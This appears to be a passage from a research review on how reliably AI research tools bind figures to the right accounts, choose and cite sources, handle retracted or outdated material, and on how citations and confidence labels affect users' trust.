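The term *V*ᵢ(1 − *B*ᵢ) equals 1 only when a claim passes on value and fails on binding. Subtracting the two overall pass rates does not show how often this happens, because claims that fail on value but pass on binding offset these errors. On financial statements, 18 of DeepSeek's 335 claims (5.4%) passed on value and failed on binding. Slightly more failed on value and passed on binding, so the overall pass rate was lower on value (91.6%) than on binding (92.5%).

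### Results by filing type

The researchers ran the three models in October 2026. Each model wrote search queries, quoted the lines it needed, chose the calculations and wrote a short report with citations. The table gives percentages of scored claims.

| Filing type | Model | Passed on value | Passed on binding | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 1.8 |
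| | GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 91.6 | 92.5 | 5.4 |
| Deferred compensation | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 99.1 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.4 | 93.7 | 6.2 |
| Form 13F holdings | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.9 | 81.8 | 18.2 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 97.7 | 82.7 | 17.3 |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9 | 65.4 | 34.3 |

The models rarely miscopied a number. Claude and GPT-6 Astra also did well on binding for financial statements and deferred compensation, but all three models did much worse on Form 13F. Some of the rules for reading that form are not printed beside the figures. For example, managers reported values in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on.

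"Right number, wrong account" errors made up 82% of Claude's failing claims, 77% of GPT-6 Astra's and 68% of DeepSeek's. These shares are high partly because the category includes correct calculations on the wrong inputs. For instance, when asked about Jefferies' three largest positions, DeepSeek correctly calculated how much one of the firm's Alphabet holdings had grown but left out the largest position. Without such calculation errors, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%.

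In 37 cases the number matched the reference answer, although the evidence was for something else, usually another year. In one case, a model answered a question about a limit in Apple's fiscal 2022 pay plan using the fiscal 2024 statement. The limit was 50% in both years, so the answer was right by luck. If the limit had changed, the answer would have been wrong, with an equally convincing citation.

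### Group holdings

The models did worst when a question asked for the combined holding of a manager and its affiliates. About 91% of the claims in their answers passed on value, but only 48.5% of Claude's, 43.0% of DeepSeek's and 41.9% of GPT-6 Astra's passed on binding. When a question asked for one manager's position on the same form, at least 87.8% of each model's claims passed on binding.

Questions about group holdings were 11% of the test but produced 44% of the "right number, wrong account" errors. In half of those group errors, the model gave one firm's holding as the whole group's. For example, Claude reported 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as Prudential's group holding, but that was the holding of one affiliate, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203. An analyst might not question the wrong figure because it looks plausible.

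To find the right total, a tool must gather several firms' reports and read a column that names the other managers who share each position. It should add an affiliate's rows only when that column links them to the group. In 24 of the 60 group questions, no affiliate's shares counted, so the right answer was the manager's own holding.

Only nine groups had usable data. When the researchers resampled whole groups to allow for this, the plausible range for Claude's binding rate was 29% to 68%. The test is good evidence that these models have trouble with group totals, but it does not give a precise error rate.

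### How far to trust the scores

The models could use only one keyword search system, with up to six queries and five passages per query. In a separate trial with standard queries, this search found all the necessary evidence for 57% of the questions, and for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. Some errors therefore occurred because the search missed a document. A commercial tool with a better search might make fewer of these errors, but NumTrace did not test any.

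The automatic scorer also makes mistakes. An early version passed only 70.8% of Claude's claims on the binding check. After the researchers corrected the scorer, the pass rate for the same answers rose to 93.8%. They then made no further changes to it and had a financial analyst check 360 sampled claims against the filings. When the sample was weighted to represent all the claims, the analyst passed 88.0% on binding and the scorer passed 90.6%.

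These totals are close partly because errors in the two directions offset each other. About 5% of the claims the scorer passed were wrong, and about 20% of those it failed were right. The scorer passed too many claims about group holdings, where the analyst rejected 11 of the 14 sampled claims it had passed. The analyst had seen labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the review.

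Some errors are also less misleading than their label suggests. GPT-6 Astra gave the same ExxonMobil figure as Claude, but correctly described it as long-term debt due within one year. The scorer marked the claim as an error because the question asked for all debt due within one year. An analyst who read the sentence closely would have seen that it was true but did not answer the question.

Zhu and colleagues do not rank the models, because each model answered every question only once and the share of claims the scorer could assess varied between models. The scorer left out 37% of Claude's claims and 4% of GPT-6 Astra's, mostly because it had no reference figure for the cited source.

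### Checking figures before an analyst sees them

NumTrace measures errors after the fact, using reference answers that a tool in actual use would not have. Other researchers have built systems that check a figure before the analyst relies on it.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims. For each numerical claim, it extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for a match in the filing's tables. It recalculates ratios and other derived figures from their inputs. It then gives a single verdict of supported, contradicted or unverifiable, so a developer cannot count binding errors separately from copying errors.

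FinGround caught 90% of the false claims in a test set of answers from two older OpenAI models, and 93% of the claims it flagged were false. It caught only 71% of the false claims whose value was within 5% of the right one. Confusing two similar accounts can easily produce an error that small; the two ExxonMobil figures, for example, differ by 1.3%.

In a four-week trial at one firm, 24 analysts strongly preferred citations to a table cell, such as the row "Operating Income" and the column for 2024, over citations to a paragraph. They most valued a note that showed the answer's figure beside the conflicting figure in the source. The trial had no comparison group. It also counted missed errors only when an analyst noticed them, so the reported miss rate of 3.8% may be too low.

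*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) keeps the check more independent of the model's answer. A language model first proposes which figures and calculation the question requires. The system then takes the figures from machine-readable data in the filing, matching the concept, period and unit. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. Finally, a program called a solver tests whether the answer matches the calculated result, allowing for rounding. For example, Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025 are $62,151 million, the sum of $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. VeriFin accepts an answer that matches, rejects one that does not, and abstains if it can't establish a figure or the formula.

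Across six models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it withheld many right ones. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions about company filings, it accepted 34 of GPT-5.5's answers, rejected six that were right and abstained on 20. A language model acting as judge accepted 57 right answers to the same questions, but also nine wrong ones. An analyst who can look up a missing figure would probably prefer VeriFin's mistakes to the judge's.

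VeriFin made no errors in the 34 answers it accepted, but with so few acceptances, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The evidence is also weaker because the researchers built their largest test set from calculation links in the filings, and VeriFin uses those links to find formulas. VeriFin can also make binding errors itself. It rejected one correct answer for fiscal 2025 after comparing it with figures for 2026.

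### Systems that decline to answer

Some systems check the retrieved passages instead of the finished figure. In *MimirRAG*, Samuelsen, Nyström and colleagues (2026) worked with Denmark's Jyske Bank to build one for financial analysts. The system narrows the search by company, date and type of report, and a language model then discards passages that could not help answer the question. If none remain after three rounds of searching, the system reports that it found nothing relevant.

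The first version answered 76% of 150 FinanceBench questions correctly with a small model. Accuracy fell to 71% without the passage check and to 62% without the labels for company, date and type of report. Choosing the right document therefore mattered more than checking the passages afterwards.

The system gave wrong answers to 23% of the questions and declined to answer only 1%. With a larger model, some errors arose when a table had been split and the search returned only part of it. The retrieved passage was relevant but incomplete, and the model often estimated the missing figures. An improved version kept more tables together, added a calculator and reached 89% accuracy with the larger model.

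Developers can also train a model to decline to answer, but it may then decline at the wrong times. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini (2026) trained a model for banks' customer assistants to reply "I don't know" when the retrieved text is insufficient. It did so for 12% of 258 test questions, compared with 4% before training. In a comparison of training methods, the best version declined 13% of the questions, and only 56% of those refusals were correct. "I don't know" from such a model is therefore weak evidence that the documents lack the answer.

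### What machine-readable tags could add

VeriFin takes its figures from XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a standard for labelling the figures in company reports so that software can read them. An XBRL tag links a figure to an accounting concept, a company, a period and a unit. These are four of the five properties in NumTrace's definition of binding.

A research tool could keep these tags when it splits a filing into passages, and show them beside the number. For the ExxonMobil figure of $4,892 million, the analyst could then compare the record with the question:

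| Property | What the question asks for | What the cited figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Exxon Mobil Corporation | Exxon Mobil Corporation |
| Concept | Debt due within one year | Long-term debt due within one year |
| Period | End of fiscal 2024 | End of fiscal 2024 |
| Unit | US dollars | US dollars |

With only a link, the analyst would have to find the difference in the filing. VeriFin also records the filing's identification number and an identifier for the individual figure, so software can return to the exact source.

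NumTrace did not test whether tags would help. The researchers used XBRL to prepare the reference answers for financial statements, but the models read plain text without the tags. The models did better on financial statements, which have tags, than on Form 13F. But they did about as well on deferred compensation, where most figures have no tags, as on financial statements, so the results do not show whether tagging made a difference. A direct test would give the same models the same questions with and without the tags.

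Tags have limits as a reliability signal. A company may choose a wrong or overly broad tag, and a missing tag does not prove that the company left the figure out of its report. XBRL tags would not have prevented the Point72 error, because Form 13F tables use a different data format. To catch that error, a tool would have to record which manager filed each row and apply the form's rules for adding up a group.

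## What a citation check misses: weak sources and unused sources

A citation check can confirm that a document exists and supports the sentence citing it, but the professional may still have little reason to believe the sentence. The document may be a marketing blog, a retracted trial or a superseded guideline. Or the model may have produced the sentence from its training and attached a matching document afterwards.

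### Curated collections and the open web

The quality of a tool's sources depends first on what it is allowed to search. Einarsson and colleagues compared a curated collection with open web search at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. They generated 287 questions from the public debate before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the EU, and Google's Gemini models answered each one twice. One answer drew on about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. The other drew on a web search, with instructions to prefer authoritative sources and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

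Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They judged each one on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

| | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
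| Had relevant sources, if it answered the question | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

Web search answered far more questions, but often from sources the reviewers would not endorse. At least one reviewer objected to a source in 35% of its answers. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness, and the reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and secondary reports cited where a primary source was available. The 6% figure for the curated articles is not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag those articles only for being out of date. Few answers had two reviewers, so there is too little data to tell how often reviewers would have agreed.

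When the curated collection lacked the material, the model usually reported that it was missing. A lawyer or doctor can then search elsewhere, but they may not notice a weak source.

The wording of an answer gave little sign that its source had been flagged. Web answers with a flagged source read about as well as other web answers, and they addressed the question and avoided hallucinations about as often. But the reviewers considered fewer of them publishable (47%, against 81%), so a careful editor would have caught some of the problem.

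Instructions to the model also had little effect. In a separate test, adding a list of trusted sites to the instructions raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. A developer who wants only approved sources would have to restrict the search itself, which would give whoever keeps the list considerable editorial power.

### Unsuitable sources in AI search

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine and law to programming, to ten models with web search. They then downloaded the cited pages where they could, and a language model (GPT-4o-mini) judged 761,495 citations on three measures:

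- **Fidelity** is whether the page backs the sentence that cites it, which amounts to support. 30.6% of citations failed.
- **Suitability** is whether that type of source is credible for the subject. A forum is a good source on programming but a poor one on medicine. 27.1% failed.
- **Alignment** is whether the page's purpose fits the question. A promotional page is a poor fit for a factual question. 5.1% failed.

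About one citation in five (19.8%) supported its claim but came from an unsuitable source, so it would have passed a check that only tested for support. In high-stakes subjects such as medicine and finance, 38.3% of citations came from unsuitable sources, compared with 21.1% in other subjects.

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on another. For GPT-5, 8.0% of citations came from unsuitable sources, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Part of the difference in fidelity may come from how the researchers identified the text each citation supports. Anthropic's system returns that text directly, but for OpenAI's models the researchers took the two sentences around each citation marker, which may include text the citation was not meant to cover.

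Nearly all the variation in suitability was between companies rather than between models from the same company. Perplexity's reasoning model had fewer fidelity failures than its standard model (18.0% against 34.1%), but their rates of unsuitable sources differed by less than two percentage points. A better model may therefore use its sources more accurately without getting better sources from the search. The companies do not disclose enough about their search systems to confirm this explanation. If it is true, a hospital or law firm should examine a tool's search collection at least as closely as its model.

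Users can't see these differences in the answer. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers contained at least one citation that failed on some measure.

The suitability score depends on the type of source rather than the individual document, which seriously limits its professional use. An excellent blog by a specialist could fail, and a retracted trial would probably pass as research.

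### Retracted papers

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles, most of them medical. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article. They then asked whether the article had been retracted and why.

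ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for research, did so for none. The tools' topic overviews and lists included between 2 (Microsoft Copilot) and 8 (SciSpace) of the 15 articles without a warning. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues also report in the study's preprint that OpenEvidence, the medical tool, answered all five questions correctly for 2 of 13 articles. It did well on topic overviews but badly when asked directly about retraction.

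The scoring was strict, since an answer that called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. But a tool could pass the overview questions by not finding the article. The test used only 15 articles, so the ranking of the tools is uncertain, and the products have changed since.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, tested chatbots on a larger set of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in a little under two-thirds of those. Grok 3 relied on retracted papers in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than half of them. DeepSeek did so in only one answer, but it invented references in 82, so its low figure doesn't mean it was more reliable. The researchers wrote each question to lead to a particular retracted paper ("Which study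 concludes that…"), so the chatbots relied on retracted papers much more often than a doctor would see in ordinary use, and how often they failed to mention the retraction is more informative.

A model is unlikely to recognise a retracted article from its text. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, without internet access. In 82% to 88% of cases, they answered that the article had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction about 34,070 other articles.

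A tool therefore has to check each article's status in a current record, such as PubMed's retraction notices, before it shows the citation. The librarian Aaron Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that Elicit and Ai2 ScholarQA were among the tools that flagged a well-publicised retracted paper. Tay also warns about PDFs that users upload. A copy saved before the retraction carries no notice, so the tool would have to identify the article and look up its status.

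### Outdated guidelines

A replaced guideline can be harder to spot than a retracted article because it was good advice when it was published. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can present an outdated recommendation with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A doctor who checks the citation will find that it does support the recommendation.

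*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models on 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a guideline. The options included the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". Without search, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the old one 15% of the time. The models' accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the end of their training data. The researchers suggest that recent guidance appears less often in the training text. If so, a doctor can't assume that a model is up to date on everything published before its training ended.

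Search helps less than one might expect. Guan and colleagues found that adding search tools changed the results by between −3% and +14%. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's more recent Gemini models on 630 patient scenarios, each of which depended on a change to BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference, between December 2025 and September 2026. Web search raised the share of answers that followed the new advice by 4.6 percentage points, but the models still did far worse than when they received the new guidance directly. Google's models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, so the absolute scores may be unreliable, but this affects the comparison between search and supplied guidance less.

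These results favour a curated medical collection over the open web, provided somebody keeps it current. At Evrópuvefur, nobody had updated the curated articles since 2013, and reviewers flagged 18 of the citations to them as outdated. A publication date beside the citation would help, but an old guideline may still be in force, and a recent review may repeat advice that has since changed. A notice that a newer version exists would help a doctor more, like the warning a lawyer gets from a citator when a case has been overruled.

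### How a model can cite a document it did not use

A model that answers from its training, or "memory", can still cite a retrieved document on the same subject.

van Dort and Heuss looked inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to see what prompts it to cite. They ran each question twice. In one run the model received a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other an irrelevant document with a similar structure. They analysed cases where the model cited the relevant document but not the irrelevant one.

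They then copied some of the model's internal values, called activations, from one run into the other. After each change, they measured the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop:

score = (preference after the change − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

They copied activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant one and scored the effect, where 1 meant the change fully restored the preference for citing and 0 meant it had no effect.

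Although the question was worded identically in both runs, changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model appears to detect that the name occurs in both the document and the question, and this match later helps trigger a citation. The activations at the answer were not among the most important, although they should have been if citing depended on how the model had produced the answer.

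The researchers also adjusted the parts of the model involved. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them by 40% removed 9 of 13 wrong ones. But strengthening them across the whole set of questions also made the model cite irrelevant documents slightly more often. The adjustment mainly changes how readily the model cites. The study covers one small model and simple questions, and the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers. The study shows that a citation can depend largely on matching names, but it doesn't provide a way to identify which citations are unfaithful.

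### Changing the source to see whether the answer changes

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested faithfulness without looking inside the model. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory.

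When the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967 in the source passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967". The answer is wrong, but the citation is faithful. When the start of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, the same model still answered 1037, the true date, and cited two passages that no longer gave that date.

Across six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers carried a citation, about the same as for answers taken from the passages. The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved the date:

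| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B: answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B: answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The smallest change gives the fairest estimate, because it is sensible for a model to reject an absurd date. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the altered value but flagged it as doubtful. For example, it gave 2029 as the year a television series ended and added that the dates seemed unusually high. A professional would find this kind of note more useful than either value alone.

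These rates are lower than the 12% to 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported for a different test. The 57% came from a condition designed to provoke the problem. Abbas and colleagues also got higher rates at first, 18.7% instead of 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, because they had left the original value in some passage titles, where the model could still read it.

The test has two important limits. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models. Larger Qwen models generally answered from memory more often, but the test doesn't show whether this trend continues beyond that size. The test also creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory. In ordinary use the two usually agree, and then the test can't show which one the model used.

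### Can software detect an unused source?

Abbas and colleagues compared ten detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen answer from memory than to a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Software that checks whether a passage supports a statement averaged 0.51, no better than guessing. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, but not their experiment, in which the passages no longer contained the model's answer. The software should have detected, for example, that the passage gave 1866 and the answer gave 1037. A program that compared the numbers directly would probably have caught many of these cases, but it would not help when the passage agrees with the model's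 memory.

Removing passages to see whether the model became less confident of its answer worked only slightly better, because other passages or the model's memory could still supply the same value. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages, and scored 0.79 on average. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the detector had to find the disputed value itself. These methods also need the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers don't disclose, and they mainly detect whether the model could have answered without the passages rather than whether it did.

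Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. Suppose that missing an answer from memory is *c* times as costly as flagging a sound citation, and that a share *p* of the flags are right. Flagging is worthwhile only if:

*p* × *c* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *c*)

If a false flag is as harmful as a missed case, more than half the flags must be right for flagging to be worthwhile. At best, 45% were right, so the researchers conclude that flagging is not worthwhile. If a missed case is five times as harmful, which is plausible in medicine, only 17% of the flags need to be right. On that assumption, flagging reduced the total harm for Qwen2.5-14B by 46%, but it meant flagging 35% of the answers. Doctors might soon ignore a warning that appears so often.

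### When an unused source matters

A model may answer from memory and cite a source only because it agrees with that answer. Such an unfaithful citation usually does little harm to a professional who reads the source, but reading it is not always enough. In an invented example, a hospital's tool retrieves three current guidelines that give a dose of 5 mg and an old one that gives 10 mg. The model produces 10 mg from its training and cites the old guideline. A doctor who opens the citation finds the dose there and may accept it. The tool could prevent this by showing that other retrieved documents disagree, without having to determine whether the citation is faithful.

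A doctor who doesn't open the sources can't rely on a statement just because it has several citations. In one of Abbas and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B gave a film's date from memory and cited three passages that no longer contained that date.

Unfaithful citation also matters to an organisation that updates its documents and expects the tool's answers to change. A hospital can test for it without access to the model's internals by copying its document collection, slightly changing a dose wherever it appears in the copy, including in titles, and asking the tool for that dose again. If the tool still gives the old dose with a citation, updating the real guideline may not change its answer either.

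## Experiments with the general public

Researchers study how people respond to citations and other reliability signals by varying what appears beside an AI answer and comparing people's reactions. In most of these experiments, they recruit members of the public online and ask participants how much they trust the answer. Fewer experiments measure whether participants made better decisions.

### Citations raise trust slightly

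*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations appeared as small numbers, and hovering over one displayed a web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 saw addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

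Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gain from one citation was small, at about 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). Trust was not significantly higher with five citations than with one.

After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they report no test of the 0.13-point increase across all the answers, and it is small enough to be due to chance. They also treat about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

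Even the relevant citations could not have been faithful, because the website searched Google for them only after the chatbot had answered.

A much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), showed answers to nine questions on public affairs and health to 4,927 American adults. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. One group of 785 saw the answers with reference links, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale.

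For some questions, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Li and Aral describe this as trust in hallucinated references, but most of the links were still valid, and people had to click on the bad one to discover the problem. The result shows that one bad link can go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that invented citations are as persuasive as real ones.

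An answer that the researchers had not altered is more concerning. When asked how governments fight inflation, Google's system included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited the article "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though one of them led to evidence of the mistake. This was one of nine questions that the researchers analysed separately, so the result needs repeating.

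### Why more trust does not mean better decisions

A signal can raise people's trust ratings equally for right and wrong answers, leaving them no better at telling the two apart. Ding and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot's answers were right, so their experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

For a question with two possible answers, the effect of a signal on a person's accuracy is:

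change in accuracy = *p* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the share of the tool's answers that are right, *a* is the rise in agreement with right answers, and *b* is the rise in agreement with wrong ones. If the tool is right half the time and a signal raises both kinds of agreement by ten percentage points, accuracy does not change.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of agreement. 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta gave them an answer to each question, and half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

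The table gives the percentages. The last column uses the same results to estimate accuracy with a tool that is right 80% of the time, assuming that people would react to each answer in the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Accuracy in the experiment | Estimated accuracy with a better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 | 58.1 |
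| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 66.0 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 65.1 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 | 68.5 |

Sources without explanations increased people's agreement with right answers and reduced their agreement with wrong ones, which is what a reliability signal should do. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) likewise found that an AI-written explanation raised trust and acceptance, but people detected fewer of the AI's errors with the explanation than with only the source PDF.

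By Kim and colleagues' figures, adding an explanation to a tool's sources improves users' accuracy only if the tool is right more than about 57% of the time. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the tool must be right more than 87% of the time for the explanation to be worth adding. A law firm might therefore prefer sources alone even with a fairly accurate tool.

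Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. Average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although about two-thirds of people still answered incorrectly. Developers who measured only confidence would therefore have mistaken this result for a success.

The experiment probably tested sources under favourable conditions, because the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The researchers also chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer correctly, and people found the wrong answers more plausible than the right ones. Participants did not answer before seeing Theta's response, so the experiment can't be used to calculate RAIR or RSR.

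Contradictions within an explanation also made people more careful. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the difference may be partly due to the questions.

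Citations that lead to the steps of a data analysis may have an effect similar to that of Theta's sources. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), such citations tended to make correct statements seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so.

General warnings seem to help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that only implied its answer. Such measures can change how much people rely on AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

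### Few people open the sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Opening a source may not explain all of this difference, because more careful people may be more likely to click.

Other studies also found little checking:

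- In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hovered over a citation for only 9.8% of the answers that had one. Of those who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.
- *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references for every chatbot, but their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.
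- *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people very rarely clicked on sources cited in AI Overviews during ordinary browsing.

People describe themselves as more careful than click counts suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and only 39 said they never verified answers. Some of the others may check by searching elsewhere, which click counts don't include.

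Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But the experiment did not assign people to check, so it can't show whether distrust led people to check or poor citations reduced their trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the assumption that people check less as they trust more, and notes that the earlier research it reviews had not directly tested this in everyday chatbot use. A lawyer, for example, might trust a tool and still routinely check every citation.

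### Telling people what is wrong with an answer

A tool could tell people about a problem with an answer instead of leaving them to find it. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of RAG answers. The system wrote the better answer from passages that covered the question well, and the worse one from partly relevant passages or from the model's memory. The workers chose the answer they trusted more in each pair, then chose again after seeing a truthful note about each answer.

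Participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes (28%) and in 165 of 300 with them (55%). The notes had a far larger effect than adding links did, but they were blunt. In one, participants read that the response "has no traceable origin". A real tool would first have to detect that its answer had no source, which current detectors do poorly.

The evidence is also limited because six workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone judged the same pair twice, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Even with the notes, workers failed to choose the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion.

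### What people think "confidence" means

A confidence label is shorter than a note about sources, but people disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them medical answers with labels such as "high confidence" or "85%". The interviewees gave several interpretations:

- the probability that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
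- how much of the answer comes from the cited source
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

Only the first of these interpretations matches the usual meaning of calibration. Someone who takes 85% to mean agreement with the source may not realise that the source could be wrong, and someone who thinks the AI has already checked may not check at all. Some interviewees switched between meanings within a conversation. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each interpretation is, but developers can't assume that users will understand a bare percentage.

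Interviewees wanted to know what the score was based on. They also preferred to see an excerpt from the source, because it would save them from searching a whole page.

### Confidence labels and source icons in a large experiment

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong. One gave the drug's starting dose as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

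Each person saw one answer, either with no indicator or with one of five: a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. They rated their trust from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

The type of indicator accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in the first trust ratings. Trust was slightly higher with confidence labels and source icons than with percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively. No indicator significantly raised or lowered trust compared with showing none. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages, so asking users what they want is a poor way to predict how a signal will affect them.

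The researchers labelled answers as high or low confidence at random. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so people did not notice when it was misleading. Such labels might help a little if well calibrated, but would do harm if badly calibrated.

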